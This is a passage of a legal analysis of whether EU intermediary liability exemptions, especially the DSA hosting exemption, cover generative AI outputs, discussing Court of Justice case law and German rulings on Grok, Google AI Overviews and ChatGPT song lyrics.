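# The EU hosting exemption and liability for generative AI outputs

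## What the EU exemptions protect, and on what conditions

European Union law shields online intermediaries from liability for information that other people supply. An internet access provider is not liable for a libel sent over its network, and a web host is not liable for a customer's page as long as it knows of nothing illegal on it. Lawyers call these rules liability exemptions, or safe harbours. They date from 2000, when the typical intermediary only carried or stored what other people wrote.

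Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local business owner, and it generates a false statement that the owner was convicted of fraud. The user passes the answer on, and the owner loses customers and sues the company that offers the chatbot. The company replies that it is only an intermediary because the user typed the prompt, software processed it automatically, and no employee saw the result. Whether this defence works depends on conditions that lawmakers wrote for networks and storage. If it works, the owner gets no damages from the company unless the company knew about the statement and left it in place. If it fails, the owner still has to prove a claim under ordinary defamation law.

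### From the E-Commerce Directive to the Digital Services Act

The exemptions first appeared in the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), or E-Commerce Directive. Its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, justify them mainly on market grounds (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(1999)427*, 2000). National laws and courts treated intermediaries differently, which hampered cross-border services and distorted competition. Free expression was also a concern. Van de Kerkhof, in *To Host or Not to Host* (2025), describes the chosen model as a middle way between no liability, which would leave people harmed by illegal content without a remedy against the host, and strict liability, which would force hosts to control everything their customers posted. Under strict liability, much lawful speech would be removed along with the unlawful.

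The Directive's drafters borrowed the mechanism from American copyright law, where protection depends on what the provider knows. It is much less generous than the better-known American rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Busch explains in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* that Section 230 gives near-absolute immunity, with exceptions such as federal criminal law, while the Directive protected a platform only if it did not know that it was hosting illegal content or removed the content once it knew.

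The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has replaced these articles. Article 12 of the Directive, on mere conduit services, became Article 4 of the DSA, Article 13, on caching, became Article 5, Article 14, on hosting, became Article 6, and Article 15, the ban on general monitoring duties, became Article 8. Article 7 of the DSA, on voluntary moderation, is new. Each member state had to write the Directive into its own law, and the results diverged. The DSA is a regulation, so it applies directly throughout the Union, and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The wording of the conditions barely changed, and Van de Kerkhof reports an academic consensus that the substance did not change either. Judgments on the old articles therefore still guide courts on the new ones.

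### Conduit, caching and hosting

A café that offers Wi-Fi is a mere conduit because it transmits what its customers send or gives them access to a network. Under Article 4, it is not liable for that traffic if it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. None of these conditions concerns what the café knows about the traffic. The café keeps the exemption even if the information is stored automatically and briefly, as long as the storage serves only the transmission.

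Caching is temporary copying that speeds up delivery. A content delivery network, for example, keeps copies of a news site on servers near its readers so the pages load faster. Under Article 5, the copying must be automatic, intermediate and temporary, and its sole purpose must be to make onward transmission more efficient or, since the DSA, more secure. The provider may not modify the information. It must respect any conditions on access, such as a paywall, follow the industry's usual rules on updating copies, and not interfere with the lawful tools that site owners use to measure their traffic. It must also act quickly to delete its copy once it actually knows that the original has gone offline or that a court or authority has ordered its removal.

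Under the DSA, a host stores information that a user of the service (a "recipient") has supplied and asked it to store. Hosting covers cloud folders, web hosting and file sharing. It also covers social networks, which store users' posts and spread them to the public. Article 6, the hosting exemption, does not expressly ban modifying the information. A system that composes new text would struggle to satisfy Article 4 or 5, so hosting is the exemption an AI provider could most plausibly claim.

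Once a service qualifies as hosting, its protection depends on what it knows, and the threshold varies with the remedy. In general, the host must lack actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. For protection against a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts or circumstances that make the illegality apparent. Such awareness is easier for a claimant to show than actual knowledge. According to Van de Kerkhof, it can lead only to damages, while actual knowledge can also lead to criminal liability.

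A provider does not lose the hosting exemption just by knowing in general that some customers break the law. The knowledge must concern something specific, and the test is what a "diligent economic operator" would have identified. The Court of Justice of the EU has left little room to read that test as a duty to investigate. In the YouTube litigation, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, one of the Court's independent advisers, argued that the provider's actual knowledge matters, not what it would have known with more care. The Court largely agreed.

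Hosts usually learn of illegal content through notices. Article 16 obliges them to run an electronic mechanism through which anyone can report such content, with an explanation of why it is illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. A notice gives the host actual knowledge of the item if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". National courts must still weigh a vaguer notice when they decide what the host was aware of. Defamation is harder to recognise than an image of child abuse, because a false report of a fraud conviction looks exactly like a true one. A business owner who attaches a clean court record therefore gives the host far more to act on than one who merely denies the story.

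A host that obtains knowledge of illegal content keeps its exemption if it "acts expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. The DSA sets no general deadline, and what counts as expeditious varies with the content. Special legislation on terrorist material allows one hour after an official removal order. By contrast, France's constitutional court in 2020 struck down a national law that set removal deadlines of 24 hours or less, because hosts in doubt would delete lawful speech to be safe.

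The article has two exceptions. A host is not protected when the user acts under the host's authority or control, for instance when a marketplace sets its traders' prices. A marketplace also cannot use the exemption against consumer protection claims if its presentation would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplied the product or the information.

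### Monitoring, moderation and court orders

Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegality. Without this ban, the knowledge condition would mean little, because a host required to read everything could hardly claim not to know about illegal content. In 2011 and 2012, in two cases brought by the Belgian rights society SABAM, the Court enforced the ban by refusing to let national courts order preventive filtering of all users' data for copyright infringements.

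Courts may, however, impose specific duties on hosts. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook (2019), a defamation case, the Court accepted that a judge may order a host to remove posts identical to one already found unlawful. The order may also cover posts with equivalent content, provided the host need not assess each one independently. Critics object that finding equivalent posts requires automated filters, and that these filters handle context poorly. This dispute would be more acute for chatbots, because they seldom repeat a false statement word for word.

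Under the older law, a host that searched its own servers for illegal material risked losing its exemption, because it might acquire knowledge of that material or appear too involved to be a mere intermediary. This gave hosts a reason not to search. Under Article 7, a provider does not lose an exemption *solely* because it investigates or removes illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with diligence. However, moderating well does not make a provider a host, and a provider that finds a specific illegal item still has a duty to act on it.

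Article 6(4) preserves the power of courts and administrative authorities to order even a fully protected host to terminate or prevent an infringement. This is consistent with the exemption, which protects hosts from being held responsible for harm through damages or penalties. An injunction stops the harm, and the host is often the only party with the technical means to do that, whether or not it did anything wrong. The order needs a legal basis in other Union or national law, since the DSA supplies none. A successful hosting defence would therefore block the business owner's claim for money, but the owner could still seek an order requiring the company to stop the false statement.

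### The neutrality test

A host also loses the Article 6 exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the information, although the article's text does not state this condition. The Court based the test on Recital 42 of the Directive, which confined the exemptions to activity of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature", in which the provider neither knows nor controls the information.

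The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Google Adwords* (2010), usually called Google France. Google's AdWords service let advertisers reserve keywords, and when a user searched for one, Google displayed the advertiser's link and a short commercial message under the heading "sponsored links". Louis Vuitton and other claimants sued because searches for their trade marks brought up ads for competitors or sellers of imitations. SCL's *Google AdWords*, a note from the Society for Computers and Law, explains that the Court found Google stored information for advertisers, namely the keywords, the link and the text of the ad. The remaining question was whether Google was neutral. The Court's Advocate General would have refused the defence because of Google's relationship with its advertisers, but according to The 1709 Blog (2010), a copyright law blog, the judges held that the financial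 relationship was not relevant. They left the final assessment to the French courts, but added a point of interest for generative AI, that Google's part in drafting the commercial message or selecting the keywords would be relevant to whether its role was active.

In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), L'Oréal complained about eBay listings that infringed its trade marks. eBay did not become active by storing sellers' offers, setting the terms of service and taking payment. It did become active by helping sellers optimise the presentation of their offers or by promoting those offers, because an operator that works on a particular listing comes to know or control its content.

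YouTube and Cyando (2021) concerned copyright works that users had uploaded without permission, in one case to YouTube and in the other to Cyando's file-hosting service. Besides storing videos, YouTube indexed them, offered a search function and recommended videos based on each viewer's profile. The Court held that these activities were not enough to show specific knowledge of illegal content, and the DSA adopted this point in Recital 22.

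The three judgments are not perfectly consistent. YouTube's recommendations promote videos much as eBay promoted listings, but only eBay's conduct pointed to an active role. The best way to reconcile the judgments is probably to say that a host stays neutral when it automatically treats all content alike, but not when it helps shape or promote a particular item. Van de Kerkhof describes neutrality as a spectrum from full passivity to full control, which courts must apply case by case. Recital 18 of the DSA repeats the active-role test and also excludes from the exemptions any information that comes from the provider itself.

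Some scholars think the exemption now stretches too far. Van de Kerkhof argues that the Court seems to have widened it while hosts grew into powerful companies. These companies earn money from the content they store, including illegal content, and can detect far more of it than anyone could in 2000. Many also run poor notice systems, although notice is what makes a knowledge-based exemption fair to victims. He proposes reading the exemption in light of the DSA's newer duties of care, so that a host that neglects those duties loses protection.

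This is a proposal for how courts should decide, and the current text gives them reasons to reject it. Recital 41 of the DSA keeps the duties of care separate from liability, and Article 54 provides its own route to compensation when a platform breaches them. Most official evaluations of the old regime also found no real support for fundamental change. The main dissenters were owners of intellectual property, who obtained a stricter regime in the 2019 copyright directive. Still, the criticism suggests that courts may be unsympathetic to an AI provider who asks them to extend the exemption to a new kind of service.

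### What the loss of an exemption means

A company that cannot use an exemption is not automatically liable. Under Recital 17 of the DSA, the rules establish only when a provider cannot be held liable for illegal content that users provide. Liability itself depends on another national or European law, which has its own requirements of fault, damage and proof. The exemptions cover every type of liability, civil or criminal, although in Russmedia (2025) the Court refused to let a marketplace operator use them to avoid its data protection duties.

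Google France shows that whether a provider is liable and whether the hosting exemption protects it are separate questions. 5RB's *Google France, Google Inc. v Louis Vuitton Malletier*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers, records that the Court dealt with trade mark infringement first and found that Google had not infringed the marks by its own use of them in AdWords. Google would have won on that point even without a hosting defence. Similarly, if the business owner in the chatbot case defeats the intermediary defence, the owner must still show that the company is liable for the statement under the applicable defamation law.

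Whether an exemption applies depends on the technical function of each service, so one company may offer some services that are exempt and others that are not. Within a service, the protection applies separately to each item of information. A host that ignores a valid notice about one post loses its defence for that post but keeps it for the others. A newspaper publisher can host readers' comments on its website while remaining responsible for its own articles. Similarly, an AI company that stores a document for a user is hosting that document. Its model's answer about the document is separate information, and the company needs a separate argument that the user provided the answer.

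## Whether AI output counts as information provided by a user

The main argument against giving AI providers the hosting exemption has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The exemption covers only information that a recipient of the service has provided.
2. A chatbot's user provides the prompt, and the AI provider's system produces the output.
3. So the output is not information that a recipient has provided, and the exemption does not cover it.

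If AI output does not count as information provided by a user, a company whose chatbot generated a false claim that someone had been convicted of fraud cannot rely on the hosting exemption. A court would not need to consider what the company knew or how quickly it responded to a notice.

### The limit to other people's information

Premise 1 comes almost word for word from the DSA. Article 3(g), in the text from the Council of the EU, requires for hosting that a recipient both provided the information and asked for its storage. An output may meet only one of these conditions. A chatbot that saves a conversation arguably stores its answers at the user's request, because the user may want to come back to them, but it does not follow that the user provided those answers.

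Recital 18 excludes the provider's own information from the liability exemption, "including" information developed under its editorial responsibility. The word "including" makes editorial responsibility an example of a provider's own information, not a requirement, so an AI company's output could be excluded even though no editor approves each answer.

In Papasavvas (2014), the Court of Justice refused the exemptions to a Cypriot newspaper publisher sued for damages over allegedly defamatory articles on its website. Angelopoulos (2014) explains in *Court of Justice of the European Union* that the national court asked about a site that carried articles by staff or freelance journalists and earned money from advertisements. The Court held that such a publisher is not an intermediary, whether or not readers pay, because it in principle knows what it posts and controls it. The exemptions can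 still apply to defamation claims between private parties if the service meets their conditions, according to IPPT's *E-commerce Directive* (2015), a summary of the judgment.

Papasavvas supports premise 1 only indirectly, because the Court relied on the publisher's knowledge and control, not on who wrote the articles. An AI provider could distinguish the case because newspaper editors normally read an article before it appears, while nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The provider would find it harder to avoid Article 3(g), because the definition depends on who provided the information, regardless of what the company knew.

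### Who provides the output

AI providers have more room to argue about premise 2. Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the law firm and consultancy AWO, raise the possibility that users "provide" an output because their queries prompt it. This argument has some merit, since a user who types "write a post saying that the baker on Mill Street has a fraud conviction" has supplied the accusation, and the chatbot adds little beyond the phrasing.

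Causing information to exist is not the same as providing it. Someone who asks a librarian a question prompts the answer, but the librarian provides it. The DSA describes recipients as people who use a service to seek information or to make it accessible, and a person who asks a chatbot a question is normally seeking information. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) quotes Hacker and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that users request information through prompts but "can hardly be said to provide this information".

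Users also have little control over the output. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the contracts of generative AI services, describes an output as the product of the user's input and a model that the company alone determines. Users who dislike the result can only change the prompt and try again. The contracts nevertheless make the user solely responsible for outputs. Such a clause may matter between the company and its user, but the baker never agreed to it, and it cannot change who counts as having provided the information under the DSA. The reply is strong when the prompt is neutral and much weaker when the user dictates the accusation.

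An AI provider could also argue that the output only restates what third parties have written, either in the training data or on web pages the chatbot looked up. This describes a list of search results fairly well. A generated answer is usually different, because the system chooses among sources, omits some of their content and writes new sentences, and it can introduce an error at any of these steps. If the answer comes from training alone, there may be no third party to name. Training compresses text into the model's parameters, and Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that nobody can then attribute the knowledge to specific sources. Even when the source is known, its author has usually not asked the AI company to store anything.

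Under English libel law, a person who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its original author. A company whose chatbot accurately repeats a libel may therefore still need an exemption. The libel rule does not answer the objection, however, because the exemptions exist to protect companies that pass on other people's statements.

A company's own information does not become information provided by a user just because the answer was generated automatically and no employee saw it. Recital 18 refers to "merely technical and automatic processing", but it means the processing of information that the recipient provided, so automation helps a company only when it handles someone else's information.

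An English judge accepted a similar defence in 2009, in Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica. Google's search results showed automatically generated snippets that attached words like "scam" to the claimant's services. The judge held that Google was not the publisher of the snippets, largely because no human had reviewed them. Binns and Edwards consider the decision a questionable precedent and call its reasoning the "automation fallacy", arguing that algorithms do what their owners have deliberately programmed and tuned them to do. A Canadian court followed the decision, while an Australian court rejected it for much the same reason as Binns and Edwards. All of these cases concern who publishes a statement under defamation law, so they are only analogies for the EU exemption.

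### Training, instructions and the active role

Even if a court rejected premise 2 and treated the output as the user's information, the AI provider could still lose the exemption by playing an active role. It selects the training data, tunes the model to produce some kinds of answer rather than others, and writes the system instructions that the model receives along with each user's prompt. Hacker and colleagues, as summarised by Lorente and Gardhouse, rely on L'Oréal v eBay. They argue that if eBay could lose its neutral position by promoting sellers' offers, so could a company whose system writes the text, because it interferes far more. The Court's remark in Google France about help with drafting an advertisement also supports their argument.

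This argument is weaker than the one about who provided the information. A role counts as active only if it gives the company knowledge of, or control over, the information in dispute, and training shapes millions of answers without anyone at the company choosing a particular one. An AI provider could compare itself to YouTube, which did not acquire specific knowledge of illegal videos by designing its recommendation system. Under Article 7, good-faith filtering of illegal material should not count against the provider either. The comparison with YouTube is limited, however, because YouTube's system arranged finished videos, while a language model determines the wording of each answer.

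System instructions could decide some cases, because some of them give the company control over what its chatbot writes. An instruction to describe a named competitor as dishonest plainly does so, while an instruction to be concise gives the company no control over what the chatbot writes about the baker. The purpose of a service also matters, because under Recital 20 a provider is not neutral if it offers its service mainly to facilitate illegal activities. A company that markets an image generator for making illegal fake nudes of real people would therefore have no exemption, even if its users counted as having provided the pictures.

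### Why mere conduit and caching fit poorly

The exemptions for transmission and caching also concern information that a recipient provided, so premise 2 is an obstacle there too. A conduit must not initiate the transmission or select its receiver, and the company arguably does neither, because the user starts the exchange and receives the answer. But a conduit also must not select or modify the information, and much of what a chatbot does is select and reword information. Recital 21 allows technical manipulation during transmission only if it leaves the integrity of the information intact, which is true of splitting a file into packets but not of paraphrasing an article.

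The ban on modification applies to caching too. An AI company that temporarily stores a web page so that it loads faster might be caching it, but the chatbot's answer about the page is new text, not a cached copy.

### Hosting the prompt and hosting the answer

Binns and Edwards report a scholarly consensus that generative models are not platforms and should not benefit from platforms' defences, in law or policy. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata conclude in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (2024) that standalone systems that create content from prompts fit none of the three intermediary categories. Barata said the same about ChatGPT a year later, in an interview for Jahangir's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2025).

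Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, writing in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), are more cautious but see serious doctrinal obstacles. Users supply only the prompt. If generating the answer counts as creating content, the company is a content provider, like a publisher, and falls outside the special liability regime. Storing content that its own system generated might also make it an active host. Bassini and Palumbo would still consider a favourable liability regime in return for DSA duties, but as a pragmatic solution, not because the existing categories fit well.

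Other commentators seem to contradict this by calling chatbots hosts. Kaun (2026) argues in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* that chatbots fit the definition of a host because they store prompts at the user's request. Kaun works for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and wants chatbot companies to have a host's duties, such as running a notice system for illegal content.

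Lorente and Gardhouse give the fullest version of the hosting argument. The user plainly provides the prompt and also asks for its storage, at least implicitly, because people return to old conversations, continue them and share them. In their view, an implicit request is enough because Recital 14 requires a "direct request" for dissemination to the public, while the definition of hosting does not include the word "direct". One can object that storage is only incidental, since people use a chatbot for its answers. That objection is weaker for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build by adding their own instructions and files. Their creators expect OpenAI to keep this material until they delete it, and can make the custom GPT available to any registered user.

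None of this extends the exemption to what the model writes. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that outputs do not meet the hosting criteria. If a user builds a custom GPT whose instructions call the baker a fraudster, OpenAI may be exempt from liability for storing those instructions until it learns of them. That exemption does not by itself cover an answer to someone else that calls the baker a fraudster.

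### Five test cases

The two premises give clearer results for some things a chatbot does than for others. The following five situations all involve a false or damaging statement about the baker.

A user pastes in a letter that accuses the baker of fraud and asks the chatbot to correct the grammar, and the chatbot returns it with the commas fixed. Premise 2 decides this case and looks doubtful here, because the accusation came from the user even though the system generated every word of the corrected version. This is probably the AI provider's best case, but the law is unsettled. The DSA does not specify whether "information" means the accusation or its wording, and helping with drafting may count as an active role. The provider must also show that it was storing the letter and not just editing it. If the chatbot changes "may have taken money" to "stole money", the stronger claim comes from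 the chatbot. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata note that there is already a debate about AI tools that significantly modify a user's content, an issue the DSA does not address.

In the second case, the user asks what a local news site reported, and the chatbot quotes a defamatory paragraph word for word. Neither the user nor the model composed the paragraph, so the result depends on premise 1. For the exemption to apply, the third-party author must also be a recipient of the service who provided the text and asked for its storage. A publisher that opts in to ChatGPT's search results, as OpenAI allows, has some claim to be such a recipient, but a site owner who never dealt with the company has a much weaker one. Ordinary search engines raise the same difficulty, and scholars disagree about which intermediary category they belong to. The company's position is worse if the model reproduces the paragraph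 from its training data without naming a source.

Now suppose the baker has a similar name to a man with a fraud conviction. The chatbot reads accurate articles about both and writes a summary that attributes the conviction to the baker. Premise 2 settles this case against the company, even though every article came from a third party, because no source contains the false statement. The system created it by combining facts about two people. Binns and Edwards mention a similar American lawsuit, in which a chatbot attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to a technology expert of the same name.

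In the fourth and clearest case, a user asks "Who is the baker on Mill Street?" and the chatbot invents an embezzlement charge. Neither the user nor any source made the accusation, so premise 2 applies fully. The company's only remaining defence is that nobody read the answer, which does not show that anyone else provided it. The result would be less certain if the user had asked for a story about the baker's embezzlement.

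Finally, the user saves that conversation and shares it through a public link. The company now stores the conversation and shows it to others at the user's request. If the user had pasted the same text into a blog, the blog's host could claim the exemption, because the user would have provided the post. The AI provider can argue that sharing a link is no different. But the false statement came from the company's own system, and Recital 18 excludes a provider's own information. The outcome therefore depends on Premise 1, and specifically on whether a user can "provide" a company with something that the company's system wrote. Storing the output at the user's request probably does not make it user-provided, since otherwise a company could gain an exemption for its chatbot's statements just by adding a share button. Even if it did, the exemption would cover only the later storage and display,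 not the original answer to the user.

Lorente and Gardhouse consider links to shared ChatGPT conversations too limited to count as dissemination to the public, because the conversations do not appear in a searchable directory. This affects whether ChatGPT is an online platform and therefore has extra duties. It does not resolve the dispute over whether the hosting exemption covers the links, because the exemption does not require public dissemination.

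### Image generators and the platforms where users post

Many harmful outputs reach the public through a company other than the one that generated them. If a user has an image generator make a fake picture of the baker in handcuffs and posts it on a social network, the network is storing information provided by its user, so it can claim the hosting exemption on the usual conditions. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata likewise think the ordinary liability rules should apply when a person publishes synthetic content on a platform. The company behind the generator cannot rely on the network's exemption. Its own claim to the exemption depends on whether the user provided the picture to it, and premise 2 suggests that the user did not.

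One company can both generate an image and host it, as with the chatbot Grok and the social network X. The company may then be exempt from liability for hosting a user's post but not for producing the image in it. If the chatbot posts the image from its own account, the hosting defence is much weaker, because no user has provided the post. The outcome is less clear when a user makes and publishes the image with a tool built into the network. The user chose to post it, but the company's system produced it, and a court could find that this gave the company control over the post as well.

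## How courts have classified AI-generated statements

### Grok's post about Campact

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied from its own account to a German-speaking user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. The list included the campaign association Campact, which, according to the post, got a high share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and sought an interim injunction against xAI, the company that operated the account.

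On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court (*Landgericht*, or LG) issued an order prohibiting xAI from making or spreading the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025, case 324 O 461/25). Each breach can cost the company up to €250,000. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but it submitted nothing on the point. The court also rejected the idea that readers do not take an AI's posts as statements of fact. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight.

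In a brief passage on responsibility, the judges held that xAI was answerable for the posts as the account's operator and had at least "adopted" them by presenting them there. Under German law, a company adopts content as its own when it visibly takes responsibility for it. The judges did not mention the DSA or consider whether xAI could claim the hosting exemption, but the result fits Recital 18, which excludes a provider's own information from that exemption. Their reasoning also relied on the account being public, so the order gives little guidance on an answer that only one user sees.

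### False fraud claims in an AI Overview

The Munich I Regional Court did address the DSA eight months later. The case, 26 O 869/26, concerned an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows with its search results.

The claimants in LG München I (2026) were a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began by confirming that the business was known for dubious practices. A second search on 26 January produced a similar text. Between them, the two overviews said that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, demanded payment twice and often changed names, and they advised readers what to do. They also linked the publishers to other companies, although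 the publishers had no connection with them according to a sworn statement. One of the cited sources, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter, and emailed a copy, demanding that it undertake to stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyers then used. A search on 10 February still brought up much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

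Google argued that it was only a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information without adopting it. It would therefore be liable only if it failed to act after someone had pointed out an obvious violation. Google said no one had done so, because it was not obvious from the notices that the publishers had no link to the other firms. It added that customers had complained online about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands, and that the disputed text had since disappeared.

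### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own content

German law lets the victim of an unlawful statement demand an injunction without proving fault, but it distinguishes between direct and indirect "interferers". A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to someone else's wrong. An online intermediary that is an indirect interferer normally has to act only after it learns of the problem. A search engine is an indirect interferer if it only helps users find other people's pages, and a direct one if it adopts their content. On 28 May 2026 the Munich court held that Google was a direct interferer.

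The court looked first at the overview's wording and structure. The text opened with a "yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and ended with recommendations. None of the linked pages had this structure, and the system had summarised and evaluated them in its own words. The court attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms.

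The court gave more weight to the claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers to the other firm or accused them of frequent name changes. The judges reasoned that if Google had shown only search results, the law firm's warning would hardly have appeared, and certainly not as the leading source.

Google relied on two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them, because nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines and a general duty to check would threaten their existence. A search engine has to act only when a specific notice shows a violation that is obvious at first glance. The Munich court found that this reasoning did not apply to AI Overviews, which are useful but not necessary because people can find their way around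 the internet with ordinary results. Google also has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, but it can check its own summary against the sources. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence for this.

The other ruling, from 2013, concerned autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was in principle responsible for the suggested search terms, because its own program had formed the combinations, but that it normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges distinguished this case, reasoning that an AI Overview formulates an answer, while autocomplete only suggests a question. The distinction has some merit, since "scam?" is a less clear accusation than "yes, this company is known for scams". But the 2013 ruling shows that a company can be responsible for its own automated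 content and still have no duty to act before it receives a complaint.

Google also argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the summary is based on other people's pages and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines and online teasers that can be understood on their own. The overview was just as self-contained and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to read all the sources anyway.

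The court was also concerned that some victims would have no effective remedy against anyone. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never made the false claims. If Google had to respond only to obvious violations, a victim whose case needed closer examination would have no effective remedy against Google either. This argument is strongest when the system has invented the accusation, and weaker when a summary repeats an accusation from a source, because the victim can then at least try to pursue the source.

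The ruling still covers some claims of that kind. Google argued that several accusations, such as the failure to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, came from customer reviews. The court answered that Google had adopted them by producing wording that did not appear in any review. On this reasoning, a paraphrase can become Google's own content even if it adds no facts.

The court rejected the hosting exemption in a single sentence, holding that Google could not rely on Article 6(1) because it did not act *only* as a host. Google could not use the notice-and-takedown rule for search engines either. The court relied on German rules on adopted statements, without examining the definition of hosting in Article 3(g) or considering whether the person searching had provided the overview. A higher court could object that the meaning of "hosting" is a matter of EU law, but it might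 well reach the same result through Recital 18.

### How much the Munich ruling settles

A first-instance court made this decision in interim proceedings, where the parties only had to show that their factual claims were credible. Google announced that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026.

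The publishers asked only for an injunction, and the court noted that Article 6(4) allows injunctions even against hosts. The refusal of the exemption would matter far more in a claim for damages.

Google had also received notice. The court left open whether a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It refused to limit the duty to *obvious* violations. That makes the duty stricter than a host's duty under the DSA, which depends on how easy the illegality is to recognise. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) suggests that the duty to check may ultimately matter more to search engines than whose statement it is.

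The publishers did not win on every point. The court refused to ban a claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim was not clearly damaging and they had not shown that it was false. It also refused to ban an accusation that did not appear in either overview and that readers could at most have inferred. Although the court had classified the overviews as Google's own content, it still applied ordinary defamation law to each statement. However, it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because the opinions in the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

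The disappearance of the original text did not help Google either, because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that the system would generate the same claims again. An AI provider may therefore face an injunction over an answer that its system no longer gives.

### The Berlin perfume ruling

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin II Regional Court decided a case about the same feature in Google's favour. In LG Berlin II (2026), case 52 O 62/26 eV, a company from a perfume and cosmetics group objected to answers about "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known brands. Users who asked for imitations of a named perfume received a list of suppliers with links to their websites. The claim covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, which lets users put questions directly to Google's AI and follow up on the answers.

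The perfume company made many of the arguments that had succeeded in Munich. It said Google created new content, controlled the algorithms and played an active role by training the AI and choosing which pages to index. But it based its claim on Article 9 of the EU Trade Mark Regulation and on German unfair competition law. The judgment never mentions the DSA, so it does not hold that AI Overviews qualify for the hosting exemption. The company also made clear that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after a notice.

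Under Article 9, a trade mark owner can stop another business only if that business itself uses the mark. According to the Court of Justice, use requires active conduct and control over the use, and the mark must form part of the business's own commercial communication. This is why the Court held in Google France that Google had not itself used the marks.

The Berlin court found no such use by Google. A reasonably attentive user would see the AI texts as a new format for search results that summarised other people's pages, and would not expect Google to create its own content. The court considered that this would hold even if the AI did not expressly refer to the source text. Google also had no determining influence on the answer, because its content depended on what third parties had published and how well that matched the query. Nothing suggested that the system favoured Google's advertising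 customers. Advertisements for imitations appeared above some overviews, but this made no difference because Google does not itself use a mark when advertisers pay it to show advertisements that use the mark.

The competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete. Any help the answers gave the sellers of imitations was at most a side effect.

### Whether Munich and Berlin conflict

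The two outcomes are compatible because the facts and the legal questions differed. The Munich overviews contained false accusations that no source had made, while the Berlin overviews summarised websites that did compare the perfumes with imitations. A company can make a defamatory statement without using anyone's trade mark, and not using a mark does not make it a host.

Commentators disagree about how much the rulings conflict. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that they do not necessarily contradict each other, because both courts asked whether the output looked like a search result or an independent statement by the provider. Grünecker thinks the courts took markedly different views of the search engine's role, and prefers the Berlin court's view because it is closer to the traditional distinction between intermediaries and content providers. It also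 cites the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as having authored every output. The code offers only weak support, because by Grünecker's own account it deals with transparency, documentation and risk management.

The two courts' reasoning does conflict on control. The Munich court found that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google had no determining influence on what they produced. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* criticises the Berlin view because the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers are structured and displayed. This criticism is persuasive for the wording of an answer but less so for the underlying facts, since Google did not decide which shops sell imitations of which perfume. The Berlin court's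 description fits a summary that reports its sources accurately, but it does not fit the Munich overviews, where the system itself made the false connection.

Classification is harder when an overview accurately paraphrases a defamatory article. Under the Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews, Google would probably have adopted the accusation as its own by rewording it, while under the Berlin court's reasoning the overview would still be a search result. An appeal court could agree with the Munich court about invented claims and still follow the Berlin court on accurate paraphrases.

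### Who is responsible for copied text

In both search cases, the main possible source of the statement other than Google was a website owner. A copyright case dealt more directly with the person who types the prompt. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), usually called GEMA v OpenAI, another chamber of the Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 on the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages music rights, showed that ChatGPT reproduced recognisable parts of them when asked questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" ChatGPT had no access to web search, so the text came from the model.

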